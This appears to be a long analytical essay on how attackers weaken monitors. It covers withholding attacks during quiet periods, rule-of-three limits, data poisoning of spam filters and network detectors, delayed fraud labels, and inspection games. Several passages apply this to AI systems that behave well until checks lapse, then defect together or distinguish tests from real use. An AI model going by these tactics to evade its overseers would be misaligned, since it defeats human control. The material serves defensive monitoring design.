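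Earlier verdicts in a conversation can also affect later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgements after a run of previous answers, and the usual verdict differed from the one in a fresh conversation in 15.3% of the combinations tested. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. Neither experiment varied how common attacks were, so they don't establish whether a long run of harmless sessions makes a monitor more lenient, but both support judging doubtful sessions one at a time.

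*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a design that researchers could adapt to test whether a monitor checks less when it expects fewer attacks. The experimenters decide how often financial summaries contain a wrong figure, tell an AI reviewer the error rate, and count how many figures it looks up. Researchers could replace the summaries with agents' records and compare a monitor that expects one attack in ten sessions with one that expects one in 10,000.

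### Cutting back after a quiet period

In the running example, withholding attacks barely shortens the review queue, but reviewers open 112 flags for each attack they stop, up from about 12.

If stopping an attack is worth 20 checks, as in the earlier example, review is worthwhile only while precision is above 5%. The gang can push precision below that level by withholding 42 of its 90 attacks. A manager who correctly does the sums for this quiet period will conclude that review costs more than it saves, as Chan and colleagues did for very rare card fraud. But the gang can resume the withheld attacks in a day, while the operator may need months to hire and train new reviewers.

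Retuning the threshold has a similar effect. Suppose the operator of the bell-curve monitor set it for 1 attack in 10,000 sessions, and the rate then drops to 1 in 100,000 for long enough that the operator adjusts. If a miss is still as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold rises from 3.04 to 3.80 and the detection rate falls from 49% to 21%. False flags fall from about 1,200 to about 72 per million sessions, which makes most of the review team look unnecessary. An operator might reasonably cut back in response, but this calculation doesn't show how often operators do.

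An operator can resist this by planning for the highest attack rate an attacker could plausibly produce, and treating the recent rate as only one guide to it. That means paying for reviewers who seem idle. They can spend the spare time on test attacks and on random samples of activity the monitor didn't flag.

### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor examines n randomly chosen sessions and finds no attacks. If each session independently has the same chance p of being an attack, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

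p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. After 3,000 clean sessions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the attack rate is below 0.1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01%, the ordinary rate in the running example, takes 30,000.

The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every attack. If the auditor recognises only a share D of them, the limit becomes 3/(Dn). An auditor who recognises 30% of attacks can therefore claim only a limit of 10/n. Withholding attacks weakens the evidence in two ways, because it keeps the record clean and makes the people who compile it more likely to miss attacks.

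Even perfect auditing can't justify assuming that every session has the same independent chance of being an attack. An attacker who has decided to wait until next year will produce no attacks this year, however many sessions the auditor checks. Suppose an operator starts with an 80% belief that there is no attacker, a 10% belief in one who strikes at random, and a 10% belief in one who is waiting. Enough clean audits would nearly rule out the random attacker, but they would raise the operator's belief in the waiting one to about 11%.

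| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of 3,000 clean sessions | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 80% | 100% | 88% |
| Attacks 1 session in 1,000 at random | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Waits for a better moment | 10% | 100% | 11% |

The clean record almost rules out the random attacker. It makes the patient attacker slightly more likely than before, because a patient attacker was certain to produce a clean record.

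Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one AI system on separate tasks, and none of them does anything harmful. The rule of three puts the rate of misbehaviour below 0.03%, but it assumes that the copies behave independently. They are the same system, so they share whatever disposition it has. If that disposition is to behave well until there are clear signs that nobody is checking, and then to sabotage the work, all 10,000 copies will defect when the checks stop.

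The company has observed one disposition, not 10,000. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%, which is too high to be reassuring. The same applies to a gang that owns 1,000 well-behaved accounts, because one decision can make them all attack.

The clean runs still put an upper bound on how often the system is likely to misbehave in situations like those it has met, including through accidents and random lapses, which may well be close to independent. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a language model as a random process and adapts methods from statistical physics to estimate how often it does something very unusual. The paper describes this kind of analysis as still in its infancy. Even a better estimate of random lapses would not reveal a disposition to misbehave that depends on a signal absent from every test.

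Repeating the same test adds little here. The company learns more by varying the situations and by staging opportunities to attack that the system can't tell from real ones. If the system can tell them apart, an absence of attacks shows only that it recognised the test.

Test attacks on the monitor are more dependable evidence because the operator chooses when they happen, so an attacker can't skew the results by waiting. If reviewers catch all of 300 independent test attacks, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that their miss rate for attacks of that kind is below 1%.

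### What waiting costs the attacker

Withholding attacks is expensive, because an attacker earns nothing from attacks it doesn't make. Suppose the gang earns $100 from each successful attack. The monitor misses 10% of the gang's 90 daily attacks, so the gang makes $900 a day and would lose $90,000 by waiting 100 days. The operator would also see much less crime during that time.

Whether the wait pays depends on how long the monitor stays weak after the attacks resume. Let m₀ be the share of attacks that ordinarily succeed and m₁ the share that succeed against the weakened monitor. An attacker who waits T days, and then has k days before the operator recovers, gives up m₀T days' worth of successes and gains (m₁ − m₀)k. If the number of daily attempts is the same before and after, waiting pays when

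k / T > m₀ / (m₁ − m₀)

| What the quiet period does | m₀ | m₁ | Days of weakness needed per 100 days of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers miss more, as in Wolfe's experiment | 7% | 30% | 30 |
| Reviewers stop opening flags, monitor detects 90% | 10% | 100% | 11 |
| Reviewers stop opening flags, monitor detects 99% | 1% | 100% | 1 |

The low-prevalence effect alone is a poor reason for a volume attacker to withhold attacks. Withholding them becomes attractive when it leads an operator to stop reviewing altogether. It also costs less against a good monitor than a mediocre one, because most of the withheld attacks would have failed anyway. Withholding only 42 attacks a day, enough to take precision below 5%, would cut the gang's cost from $90,000 to $42,000.

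Waiting has other drawbacks for an attacker. Banks cancel stolen cards, and software makers fix the flaws that an intruder was saving. Rival criminals also make withholding attacks less effective. If ten gangs share the 100 daily attacks equally, one that stops removes only a tenth of them, and the other nine keep the reviewers alert. If the monitor did weaken, those nine would benefit without having given up any attacks. Starving the monitor therefore suits an attacker who is behind most of the attacks.

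A single late attack can be worth waiting for when its prize is large compared with the steady income given up. If 100 quiet days raise the chance of one big theft from 10% to 30%, the gang comes out ahead once the theft is worth more than $450,000. An attacker with no steady income to lose only has to consider whether the opportunity will still exist. If waiting triples the chance of success, it is worthwhile as long as the opportunity has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving the wait. With a 5% risk of the opportunity disappearing each month, the attacker can wait up to 21 months.

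Someone who plans only one attack usually has to wait for others to create a quiet period, because withholding one attack hardly changes the rate. The exception is when one party is behind every possible attack, as with a firm's single dishonest employee or the 10,000 copies of one AI system. That party can bring the attack rate to zero by holding back, and it loses almost nothing by doing so if its goal is one decisive act.

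The operator has most influence over k, the recovery time. Daily test attacks reveal a fall in detection before a real attacker can use it, and on-call reviewers can return faster than new ones can learn the job. If full review resumes within a day, an attacker who wants as many successes as possible gains from waiting 100 days only if the ordinary monitor misses less than about 1% of attacks. But one day of weakened review is enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

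## Detectors that learn from traffic the attacker supplies

Many monitors update automatically, so a quiet period can weaken them without any manager deciding to reduce monitoring. Some estimate the attack rate from recent traffic and adjust their threshold to match. Others retrain on recent examples, often every week. Updating helps because both customers and criminals change their habits. But attackers supply some of the recent traffic, so they can influence how the monitor treats their next attack.

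### Estimating the attack rate without labels

An operator who knows the new attack rate can correct a detector's probabilities for prior shift, as in Elkan's conversion between base rates. Let p be the attack rate in the training data, p′ the current rate, and q the detector's probability that a session is an attack. The corrected probability is

(p′/p)q / [(p′/p)q + ((1 − p′)/(1 − p))(1 − q)]

Suppose 1% of the training sessions were attacks and the detector gives a session a 30% probability of being an attack. The corrected probability is 4% if the attack rate has since fallen to 0.1%, and 82% if it has risen to 10%.

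Usually the operator doesn't know the new rate and has no labels, or verified verdicts, for recent sessions. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, compared two ways to estimate it. The older one starts from the share of sessions that the monitor flags, f. Since f = p′D + (1 − p′)F, the attack rate is

p′ = (f − F) / (D − F)

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proved in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that an estimate of this kind approaches the true rate as data accumulate. This holds even if the detector is inaccurate, as long as it flags attacks and harmless sessions at different rates.

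Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities themselves. The program starts with a rough estimate of the attack rate and uses it to correct every session's probability. It then takes the average of the corrected probabilities as its next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested both methods on artificial data with a detector trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the new method estimated 14.7% and the older one 18.1%. Adjusting the detector's decisions with either estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to over 93%.

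They did not test rates below 10%, and the estimate is much more sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate when attacks are rare. On an ordinary day in the running example, the monitor flags 0.109% of sessions, and the formula correctly gives about 100 attacks. With the same number of attacks, the formula would give 211 if the true false-positive rate were 0.11% instead of the assumed 0.1%, and minus 11 if it were 0.09%.

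Both methods also assume pure prior shift, and decoys break that assumption. If an attacker adds 1,000 harmless decoys that all raise flags, the formula gives about 1,210 attacks on a day with 100 real ones. A program that used this estimate would lower the threshold and add more false alarms to a queue the decoys had already overfilled.

### Alternating quiet and busy weeks

Even a perfect estimate of the attack rate can mislead an operator, because it describes the past. Consider the bell-curve monitor again, on a service with a million sessions a week, where a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. Every Sunday, the operator correctly works out the past week's attack rate and sets the best threshold for it. The attacker alternates between 100 attacks one week and 10,000 the next.

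Each week, the monitor now uses a threshold suited to the previous week. As a result, it misses about half of the attacks in the busy week, then raises 67,000 false alarms in a week with only 100 attacks.

| How the operator sets the threshold | Attacks missed in two weeks | False alarms in two weeks | Average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| For last week's rate | 5,146 | 68,400 | 292,000 |
| Always for 1 in 10,000 | 5,191 | 2,400 | 261,000 |
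| Always for 1 in 100 | 670 | 133,800 | 100,000 |
| For the long-run average rate | 1,023 | 83,900 | 93,000 |
| For each week's true rate, known in advance | 715 | 67,800 | 70,000 |

Weekly updating does worse than never updating. If the attacker sent the same 10,100 attacks evenly over the two weeks, weekly updating would work well and the monitor would miss about 1,020 of them. By alternating, the attacker gets five times as many through and only has to delay some of the attacks.

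Updating the threshold more often helps until the attacker adapts. With daily resets, the threshold would be wrong for only the first day of each week, and the average weekly cost would fall to about 101,000. But the attacker could then alternate quiet and busy days, which would bring the cost back to 292,000. Daily resets also make the attack easier, because the attacker has to hold back for only a day.

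Slow updating handles the alternation well but a lasting change badly. Suppose the attack rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and stays there. Every operator who expected the old rate misses 5,140 attacks in the first week. In the second week, an operator who updates weekly misses 664, while one who averages over the past year misses about 3,740. The operator who averages over the year still misses about 1,670 in the eleventh week.

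An operator can combine the two by lowering the threshold as soon as attacks increase and raising it only after many quiet weeks. Against the alternating attacker, this gives the same result as always expecting 1 attack in 100. The monitor misses few attacks, but reviewers get about 67,000 false alarms every week. The attacker can keep the threshold low with an occasional week of many attacks, so this policy suits operators who can handle false alarms automatically.

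### Retraining a spam filter

Retraining gives an attacker more influence than a moving threshold does, because it can change which features the detector treats as suspicious. This is data poisoning, and it also depends on volume, because the attacker must supply enough of the training data.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads that was based on Graham's ideas. They assumed an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker sends spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. The organisation correctly labels these messages as spam, so the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam.

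When these messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 emails, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from a filter with that error rate. A user who turned it off would then receive all the spam it used to catch. More careful labelling would not have helped, because all the labels were already correct.

The 1% figure understates how much material the attacker supplied, because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the training set, one version of the attack contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. Earlier tests with common words had shown smaller effects. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests from 2004 in which adding such words to spam cut a filter's precision, from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other.

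Nelson and colleagues also tried two defences. One trained the filter on small samples of mail with and without each new message, and rejected the message if including it made the filter noticeably worse. This defence rejected every message from the broad attack and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against messages designed to block a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, because they did not noticeably worsen the filter's results on the test samples. It also requires several rounds of training for every message, which would take a lot of computation for a large email provider.

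The other defence reset the filter's thresholds after each retraining. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked nearly all real spam as "unsure", even when only 1% of the training mail came from the attacker.

### Gradual contamination of a network monitor

An attacker can also make a detector too lenient. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a monitor that learns the normal pattern of traffic on a large network and raises an alarm when the volume departs from it. Its operator retrains it each week on the previous week's traffic. An attacker who plans to send a denial-of-service flood along one route first adds irregular extra traffic there, so that the monitor learns to treat large swings as normal.

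With clean training data, the monitor missed 3.67% of the floods. The monitor missed 28% when an attacker who could see the traffic on one link added enough traffic during training to raise the average volume on the affected links by 10%. This is a form of dilution because the added traffic is harmless, but the attacker adds it to change the model rather than the share of attacks.

The attacker needed less extra traffic when contaminating the data slowly. When the attacker increased the average volume by 5% a week, the miss rate reached 50% after three weeks. Reaching that rate in a single week took an increase of about 18%. Before retraining, the monitor discarded any traffic it had flagged, but it rejected only about 5% of the slowly added traffic. Each contaminated model was then used to filter the training data for the next one.

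Rubinstein and colleagues ran this gradual attack on simulated traffic because the real network changed so much over six months that the monitor didn't work consistently from week to week. An attacker might need less patience on such a network, but the operator would also have less reason to rely on the monitor.

An alternative monitor called ANTIDOTE replaces the usual measures of average and spread with ones based on the median. If five links carry 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 units of traffic and an attacker raises the last to 100, the mean rises from 12 to 29.2 while the median stays at 12. An attacker has to control about half of the data to move a median as far as they like. ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original monitor on clean data and far better on contaminated data.

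However, a median-based method also ignores honest minorities. If a fifth of customers start to use a service in a new way, the model may keep flagging them as outliers until more people do the same.

### Fraud labels that depend on the detector

Retraining is harder for a bank's fraud detector than for the spam filter, whose owner can label every message. The bank's investigators have time to check only a few payments, which the detector selects. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, described this process at a payment company and tested detectors on more than 75 million real online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent.

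Each day the detector ranks the authorised payments by risk. The study assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. They call the cardholders, label the payments on those cards as fraudulent or genuine, and return the labels to the detector. Most other payments have no label until the customer disputes them. If nobody disputes a payment for perhaps a month, the company counts it as genuine. Some frauds that both the detector and the customer missed therefore enter the training data as genuine payments.

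The investigators' labels are recent but unrepresentative. Fraud might account for 40% of the cards they check but only a fraction of a percent of all payments. The 40% also depends on how well the detector worked the day before, so an operator who estimates the attack rate from these cases alone is partly measuring the detector's performance.

Estimating the attack rate from confirmed attacks can weaken a monitor even if the attacker does nothing new. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is an attack, and the operator of the bell-curve monitor starts with the right threshold, which catches 49% of attacks. The operator then counts only confirmed attacks, concludes that the rate is 0.49 in 10,000, and raises the threshold accordingly. Detection falls to 39%, so the operator confirms fewer attacks and the next estimate is lower still. After a few more rounds, detection settles at 35%. The operator could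 prevent this by dividing the number of confirmed attacks by the detection rate, but would need labels for sessions the monitor didn't flag to know that rate.

A standard way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of case that rarely get into it. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did this with the investigators' labels, the alerts became less precise. Investigators were most likely to check the riskiest payments, so the method gave those payments the least weight, although they were the most useful for ranking the next day's riskiest payments. The method worked when the researchers chose payments at random from those above €500, a selection that did not depend on whether a payment looked fraudulent.

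Training one detector on the investigators' labels and another on the older, more complete ones, then averaging their probabilities, worked better than mixing all the labels. When the researchers joined payments from two separate months to create a sudden change, the precision of the combined detector's alerts fell by 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for a detector that used only the older labels. The study also gives evidence that precision rises and falls with the attack rate. The detectors' alerts were most precise in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and much less precise in October 2014, the month with the fewest.

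Late labels also make a detector look worse than it is. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes 20 flagged accounts. The platform had deactivated all of them, many as part of a later fraud investigation. Anyone who checked such an account against the list of known fraudsters on the day of the flag would have counted it as a false alarm. An operator might then raise the threshold unnecessarily.

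*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". According to the paper, confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer, and fraudsters exploit the delay. An attacker who knows how long customers take to complain can run a new kind of fraud and stop before the labels arrive, so the detector learns to recognise a fraud that has already ended.

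Newer and more capable tools still learn from the same labels. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data, GPT-6 Astra had to decide which couriers at a simulated delivery company were stealing orders. It built several fraud models using the company's earlier decisions as labels, and reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.932 against those labels. *Argo-Bench* describes the decisions as "reliable in one direction only", so the score partly measures agreement with the old system. Astra called the labels proxies in its own note. The instructions had recommended using them, so the test doesn't show that the model would have chosen them unprompted.

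### Random audits of unflagged traffic

The most direct way to find out what a detector misses is to check some of what it didn't flag. An operator who chooses these cases at random gets labels that don't depend on the detector. But when attacks are rare, random checks find very few of them. In the running example, about 999,000 unflagged sessions a day contain 10 missed attacks. If reviewers used all 110 of their spare daily checks on randomly chosen unflagged sessions, they would find one missed attack every two and a half years on average.

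Random audits are much better at revealing a large failure. If an attacker began sending 10,000 attacks a day of a type the monitor never flags, the same 110 audits would find about one a day. At 1,000 attacks a day, they would find one about every nine days.

Reviewers can find more missed attacks by concentrating on sessions that almost raised a flag. Suppose half of the 10 missed attacks are among the 2,000 sessions just below the threshold. If reviewers audit 100 of those sessions a day, they will find a missed attack about every four days. Each attack they find represents 20 in that group, because they check one session in 20. They can spread the other 10 audits over the remaining traffic, but would need about ten days to detect the flood of 10,000 new attacks if those attacks scored low.

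*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) proposes a similar approach for insurance claims. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk, so they may never learn that the model is wrong about the others. The paper suggests selecting claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. In simulations, this appeared to correct the model over time, while always choosing the riskiest claims could leave it permanently wrong. The simulations had no attacker, and the paper offers a conjecture about when a strategy will succeed, without a full proof.

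Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, because each such check takes the place of one that might stop a fraud. A manager would therefore have to reserve time for these checks and judge investigators on more than the number of frauds they catch. Another drawback is that honest customers would get calls about ordinary payments.

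Audited cases still take time to resolve, so their labels are evidence of past risk, however many cases are audited. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proved that past labels cannot guarantee today's fraud risk without some assumption about how quickly the risk changes. The proof compares two worlds with identical past records. In one, none of today's automatically approved payments is fraudulent, and in the other they all are. Any rule based on the records gives the same decision in both worlds.

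Deng's method therefore has the operator state in advance how fast the risk might rise. It allows automatic approval only if the upper estimate of past risk, plus that rate multiplied by the average age of the audits, stays below a limit. If the limit is 1%, the upper estimate is 0.6% and the risk might rise by 0.1 percentage points a week, the audits must average less than four weeks old. This is reasonable for gradual change, but an attacker who can multiply the attack rate overnight can exceed any allowance based on past experience.

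On three financial datasets with simulated audits, and assuming that risk did not change, the method automated 67% to 84% of decisions. People still had to review 24% to 46% of all cases. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many used up the time it was meant to save. A service with a million sessions and 1,200 reviews a day could check only 0.12% of its sessions, so it would have to accept a much weaker guarantee.

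### Limiting each source and delaying updates

An operator can also limit how much any one source contributes to an estimate or a training set. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, a mathematical study of a simple self-updating detector, found that contamination succeeds when the attacker faces no constraints. If the attacker controls only a limited share of the traffic, or the operator limits false positives, the attacker can move the detector only up to a strict bound.

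In the spam experiment, one version of the attack used 90,000 different words. If the filter had learned from at most 500 words per message, the attacker would have needed at least 180 times as many messages to cover the same vocabulary. With that limit, the filter would also have learned from only part of each long legitimate email.

Per-account limits do little where accounts are cheap. Even if the operator counts only one session per account per week, an attacker can add 10,000 attacks to the data for $1,500. Counting only accounts more than a month old would make the attacker plan ahead, but it would also leave new customers out of the training data, so the detector would probably raise more false alarms about them. A per-account limit also gives a large merchant no more influence than a small one, so the detector learns less about the merchant with the most payments to protect.

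Delaying updates gives complaints time to arrive before the detector learns from the traffic. It also loses some accuracy when behaviour changes. For example, precision fell by 12.5% for the bank's detector that used only delayed labels. An operator can reduce that loss by acting on confirmed frauds at once and waiting only before treating undisputed payments as genuine. A fraud that customers never notice will enter the data as genuine, however long the operator waits.

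A delay does little against slow contamination, because the added traffic looks no worse a month later. To catch it, the operator needs to compare each new model with an old, trusted one as well as with last week's. Traffic that grows by 5% a week never looks unusual beside the week before, but after ten weeks it is 63% higher. The comparison will also flag a service that is simply becoming popular, so the operator has to find out where the growth came from before accepting the new model.

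## The attack rate as the outcome of a game

A detector that learns from recent traffic adjusts to the attacker, and the attacker can then adjust to the detector. Game theory analyses both sides' choices together. In an inspection game, an inspector can check only some activity, and an inspectee may break the rules when a check is unlikely. Researchers began studying these games in the 1960s for arms control treaties and later applied them to auditing, insurance and pollution, according to the survey *Inspection games* by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002). An inspection game predicts the attack rate from what each side stands to gain and lose, instead of taking the rate as given.

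### A worked example

Suppose an operator decides whether to inspect each session, and an attacker decides whether to use a session for an attack. The operator loses 1 for each inspection, which always stops an attack if there is one. If the operator does not inspect a session used for an attack, the operator loses 20 and the attacker gains 1. The attacker loses 4 if caught.

| | Attack | No attack |
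|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Operator −1, attacker −4 | Operator −1, attacker 0 |
| Don't inspect | Operator −20, attacker +1 | Operator 0, attacker 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the operator always inspects, the attacker stops attacking. The inspections then waste money, so the operator stops inspecting, and the attacker starts again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random, each with the right probabilities. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

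Let a be the share of sessions that are attacks and i the share the operator inspects. The operator loses 1 by inspecting a session and an average of 20a by leaving it alone. The two losses are equal when a = 1/20, or 5%. The attacker gains an average of (1 − i) − 4i = 1 − 5i by attacking and nothing by not attacking. The two payoffs are equal when i = 1/5, or 20%.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the expected payoff of an attack becomes 1 − 10i, where i is the inspection rate. This is zero when i is 10%, so inspections fall to that rate. Attacks stay at 5% because the operator's payoffs haven't changed.

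Raising the penalty leaves the operator's total cost at 1 per session. With the lower penalty, the operator spends 0.2 on inspections and loses 0.8 to attacks it didn't inspect. With the higher penalty, it spends 0.1 and loses 0.9. The share of sessions with a successful attack rises from 4% to 4.5%.

Halving the cost of an inspection would lower the equilibrium attack rate from 5% to 2.5%. The 5% rate is also the precision at which reviewers break even when stopping an attack is worth the cost of 20 inspections. An attacker who responds to the reviewers keeps the attack rate at this break-even point.

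On a real service, most sessions belong to people who would never attack. The operator's calculation still depends on the share of all sessions that are attacks, so attackers would have to add about 52,600 attacks to a million honest sessions to reach the 5% threshold. If they can't supply that many, inspecting sessions at random is never worthwhile, and they can attack as much as they like. Operators therefore need a monitor to pick out a smaller group of sessions that is worth inspecting.

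### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) called the mistake of treating an opponent's choice as a fixed probability the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to go out by estimating the chance of rain, because the rain doesn't depend on the decision. But a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of being caught as fixed, because the police also consider what drivers will do.

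Axelsson's argument has this weakness because he treated the rate of intrusions like the incidence of a disease, as if it did not respond to detection. A bank makes the same mistake if it stops looking for fraud because fraud is rare, since fraud may be rare only because the bank was looking for it.

Tsebelis concluded that a larger penalty changes how often the police enforce a law, but not how often people break it. William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook criticized his analysis in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), where Tsebelis also defended it. Bianco thought the game should be repeated instead of played once. Ordeshook argued that two players were too few and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. In *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993), Tsebelis got the same result from a model in which each side lacked information about the other and from a model with more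 choices.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that when both sides choose at the same time, the result holds only for small changes in payoffs and only if the possible policies are separate options instead of a continuous range. It fails if the policy-maker moves first.

A later objection is that the defender may receive the penalty. In *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (Chiarini and Marzano, 2016), the tax office collects the fine, so a larger fine also makes audits more profitable, and tax evasion falls. If the operator in the worked example received the attacker's penalty as money, raising the penalty from 4 to 9 would lower the equilibrium attack rate from 4.2% to 3.4%. Security operators seldom collect fines, but an operator that keeps the deposits of people who send decoys would receive the penalty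 in this way.

Heiko Rauhut tested the penalty prediction on 196 people in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009). *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes the experiment in detail. In each of 30 rounds, two people could steal from each other, and each had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points, and the inspector earned 10 if it revealed a theft. The penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

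In equilibrium, people would steal half the time at either penalty, and inspections would fall from 83% to 20% when the penalty rose. Inspections did fall, but by less. Theft also fell, and the penalty seemed to affect theft more than it affected inspections. Rauhut also found that people learned slowly in this game, so 15 rounds at each penalty may have been too few for them to reach the equilibrium.

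*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports another experiment, with 200 people, in which larger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also led to more inspections, which it does not predict. People respond to their own incentives as well as their opponents', so a penalty can deter them even where perfectly strategic players would cancel out its effect.

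### Missed attacks and false alarms

Real inspections miss some attacks. If an inspection catches an attack with probability D, the equilibrium in the worked example has an attack rate of 1/(20D) and an inspection rate of 1/(5D). When D is 50%, these rates are 10% and 40%, twice what they would be with perfect inspections. If D is below 20%, the attacker does better by attacking even when the operator inspects every session.

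Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the general condition for a state that might violate an arms control treaty. Let d be its gain from a violation that goes undetected and b its loss if the inspector detects one. If the inspector always checks and there are no false alarms, the state obeys when

chance of missing a violation < b / (b + d)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, inspections can miss up to 80% of violations and still deter them.

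Avenhaus then adds false alarms. Suppose each one costs the inspector e, and catching a violation saves v. The inspection itself costs nothing. With D and F as before, the equilibrium satisfies

attacks / harmless sessions = (e / v) × (F / D)

The ratio of true flags to false flags is D/F times the ratio on the left, so F and D cancel:

true flags / false flags = e / v

In equilibrium, precision therefore depends only on what the operator loses from a false alarm and gains from catching an attack, however good the monitor is. In the running example, suppose that a false alarm wastes one check, while catching an attack saves the equivalent of 19 checks, after subtracting the check that caught it. The monitor's D/F is 900, so attackers settle at about 58 attacks in a million sessions, and 5% of flags are real. If engineers cut the false-positive rate to a tenth, the equilibrium falls to about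 6 attacks, but 5% of flags are still real, so an operator who judged the new monitor by its precision would see no improvement.

### Committing to an inspection rate

An operator can do much better by announcing its inspection rate in advance and keeping to it. If the operator in the worked example commits to inspecting 21% of sessions, an attack loses the attacker 0.05 on average, so a rational attacker stops. The operator's cost per session is then 0.21 for inspections, instead of 1 at equilibrium. With a penalty of 9, inspecting 11% of sessions is enough, and the cost falls to 0.11. A higher penalty therefore does reduce the operator's cost once the operator can commit, which fits the exception that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found for a policy-maker who moves first.

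The promise is hard to keep. Once the attacks stop, inspections look like a waste, and a manager will want to cut them. If attackers expect those cuts, the announcement has no effect. An operator that cuts its review team after a quiet period is breaking this kind of commitment. An operator can make the promise more credible by paying for a fixed number of inspections in advance, or by having an outside auditor publish how many the operator carries out.

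In Avenhaus's version with false alarms, the inspector checks everything and announces a false-alarm rate, which is equivalent to announcing a threshold. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the inspected party can't expect to gain from a violation.

For the monitor with two bell curves, a 20% detection rate is enough to deter an attacker who gains 1 from an undetected attack and loses 4 from a detected one, if false alarms do not harm honest users. The operator can then set the threshold at about 3.84, where the monitor wrongly flags about 61 sessions in a million. The threshold with the lowest expected loss when 1 session in 10,000 is an attack would wrongly flag about 1,200 in a million. But the higher threshold relies entirely on deterrence, because 80% of attacks get through if attackers ignore the announcement.

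### When being caught costs almost nothing

All this depends on a penalty that matters to the attacker. A treaty violator may face sanctions and a dishonest employee may go to prison, but someone using a disposable account loses only the account. As the loss b approaches zero, the share of attacks the operator has to catch, d/(b + d), approaches 100%.

The table applies this to the bell-curve monitor and an attack worth $100, using the earlier prices of accounts and documents. It assumes that an attacker keeps an account until the monitor catches it.

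| What the attacker loses when caught | Detection needed to deter | Threshold | False flags per million harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $400 penalty | 20% | 3.84 | 61 |
| A $200 fake identity document | 33% | 3.43 | 300 |
| A $25 fake credit card | 80% | 2.16 | 15,500 |
| A 15-cent account | 99.85% | 0.03 | 487,000 |

To deter the attacker whose accounts cost 15 cents each, the operator would have to flag almost half of all honest sessions. Even perfect human inspectors would have to open 99.85% of sessions, and the reviewers in the running example can open 0.12%.

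Automation also makes inspections cheaper. If an automatic check were as accurate as a human one and cost a thousandth as much, the equilibrium attack rate in the worked example would fall from 5% to 0.005%. The operator could then afford to check everything, and false alarms would become its main cost, as in Avenhaus's model.

When the operator can't check enough sessions to deter attacks, the inspection game no longer determines the number of attacks. Attackers continue until another attempt would cost more than it earns on average. Suppose they choose the most valuable targets first, so that the nth attack of the day would earn $15,000/n if it succeeded. Each attempt needs a new account, which costs 15 cents, and the monitor stops 90% of attempts. The 10,000th attempt would earn $1.50 if it succeeded, or 15 cents on average. This only covers the cost of the account, so the attackers stop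 there.

The attacker would stop after 1,000 attempts if accounts cost $1.50, or if the monitor stopped 99% of attempts. If attempts were free, only the supply of targets would limit the attacks.

### Why predictable inspections fail

The equilibrium inspection rate assumes that attackers can't tell which sessions the operator will inspect. Avenhaus gives an example from public transport in Munich, using a model of ticket checks in which fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich was checking passengers at about the model's recommended rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of that cost. According to Avenhaus, one likely reason is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

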